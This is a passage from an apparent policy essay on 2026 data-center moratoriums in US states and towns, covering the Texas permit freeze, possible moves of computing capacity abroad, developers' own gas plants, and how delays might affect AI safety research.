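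State governments could do more than towns. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states, with 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, whose current or incoming governor has promised or imposed a pause. Many of these plans would probably never have been built anyway, since the national total of about 387 gigawatts is more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Thomas also notes that the governors promised pauses rather than bans, and that projects already under construction are less at risk.

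Texas shows how uncertain these pauses are. The state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits on September 21. Just before the election, SemiAnalysis's report *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to its forecast, because the state accounts for close to 30 percent of the capacity due in 2028. But *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Governor Greg Abbott ordered a moratorium. Abbott then lost the election, and by November 17 the agency was issuing permits again, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections.

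### Whether computing power moves abroad

There is no documented case from 2026 of a company moving a particular project out of the United States because of a moratorium, but there is plenty of interest in doing so. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September by AGSI, a research institute on the Arab Gulf states, says that American companies were exploring the idea and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were competing for the business. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that companies may look to Latin America.

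President Trump seems to take seriously the possibility that local opposition will push data centers abroad. On November 20 he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed data center in Finland and had not yet told his own officials about the plan. American companies were building abroad long before the moratoriums, so the choice of Finland is not evidence that local opposition drove the project there.

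If computing power does move abroad, the danger from advanced AI remains and may become harder to control. A model trained in the Gulf can do as much damage in Ohio as one trained in Texas. American inspectors would have less access to the chips, and Barnett's proposal to gather chips in monitored data centers would need the cooperation of more governments. Electricity bills and water use would no longer be a problem for the American town, so a moratorium can achieve its local goals while making AI slightly harder to govern.

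Developers can also get around a restriction at home. Thomas describes how some are building their own gas power plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. If a pause on grid connections encourages more of this, people nearby may get dirtier air, much as Germans did when coal replaced nuclear power. States can prevent this by controlling the plants' air permits, which the Texas freeze also covered.

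A delay helps safety researchers only if they have enough computing power to use the extra time, and moratoriums let companies decide how much they get. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. If a moratorium left that lab 5 percent short of computing power, the lab could make up the whole difference by stopping its safety research, without breaking the new rules.
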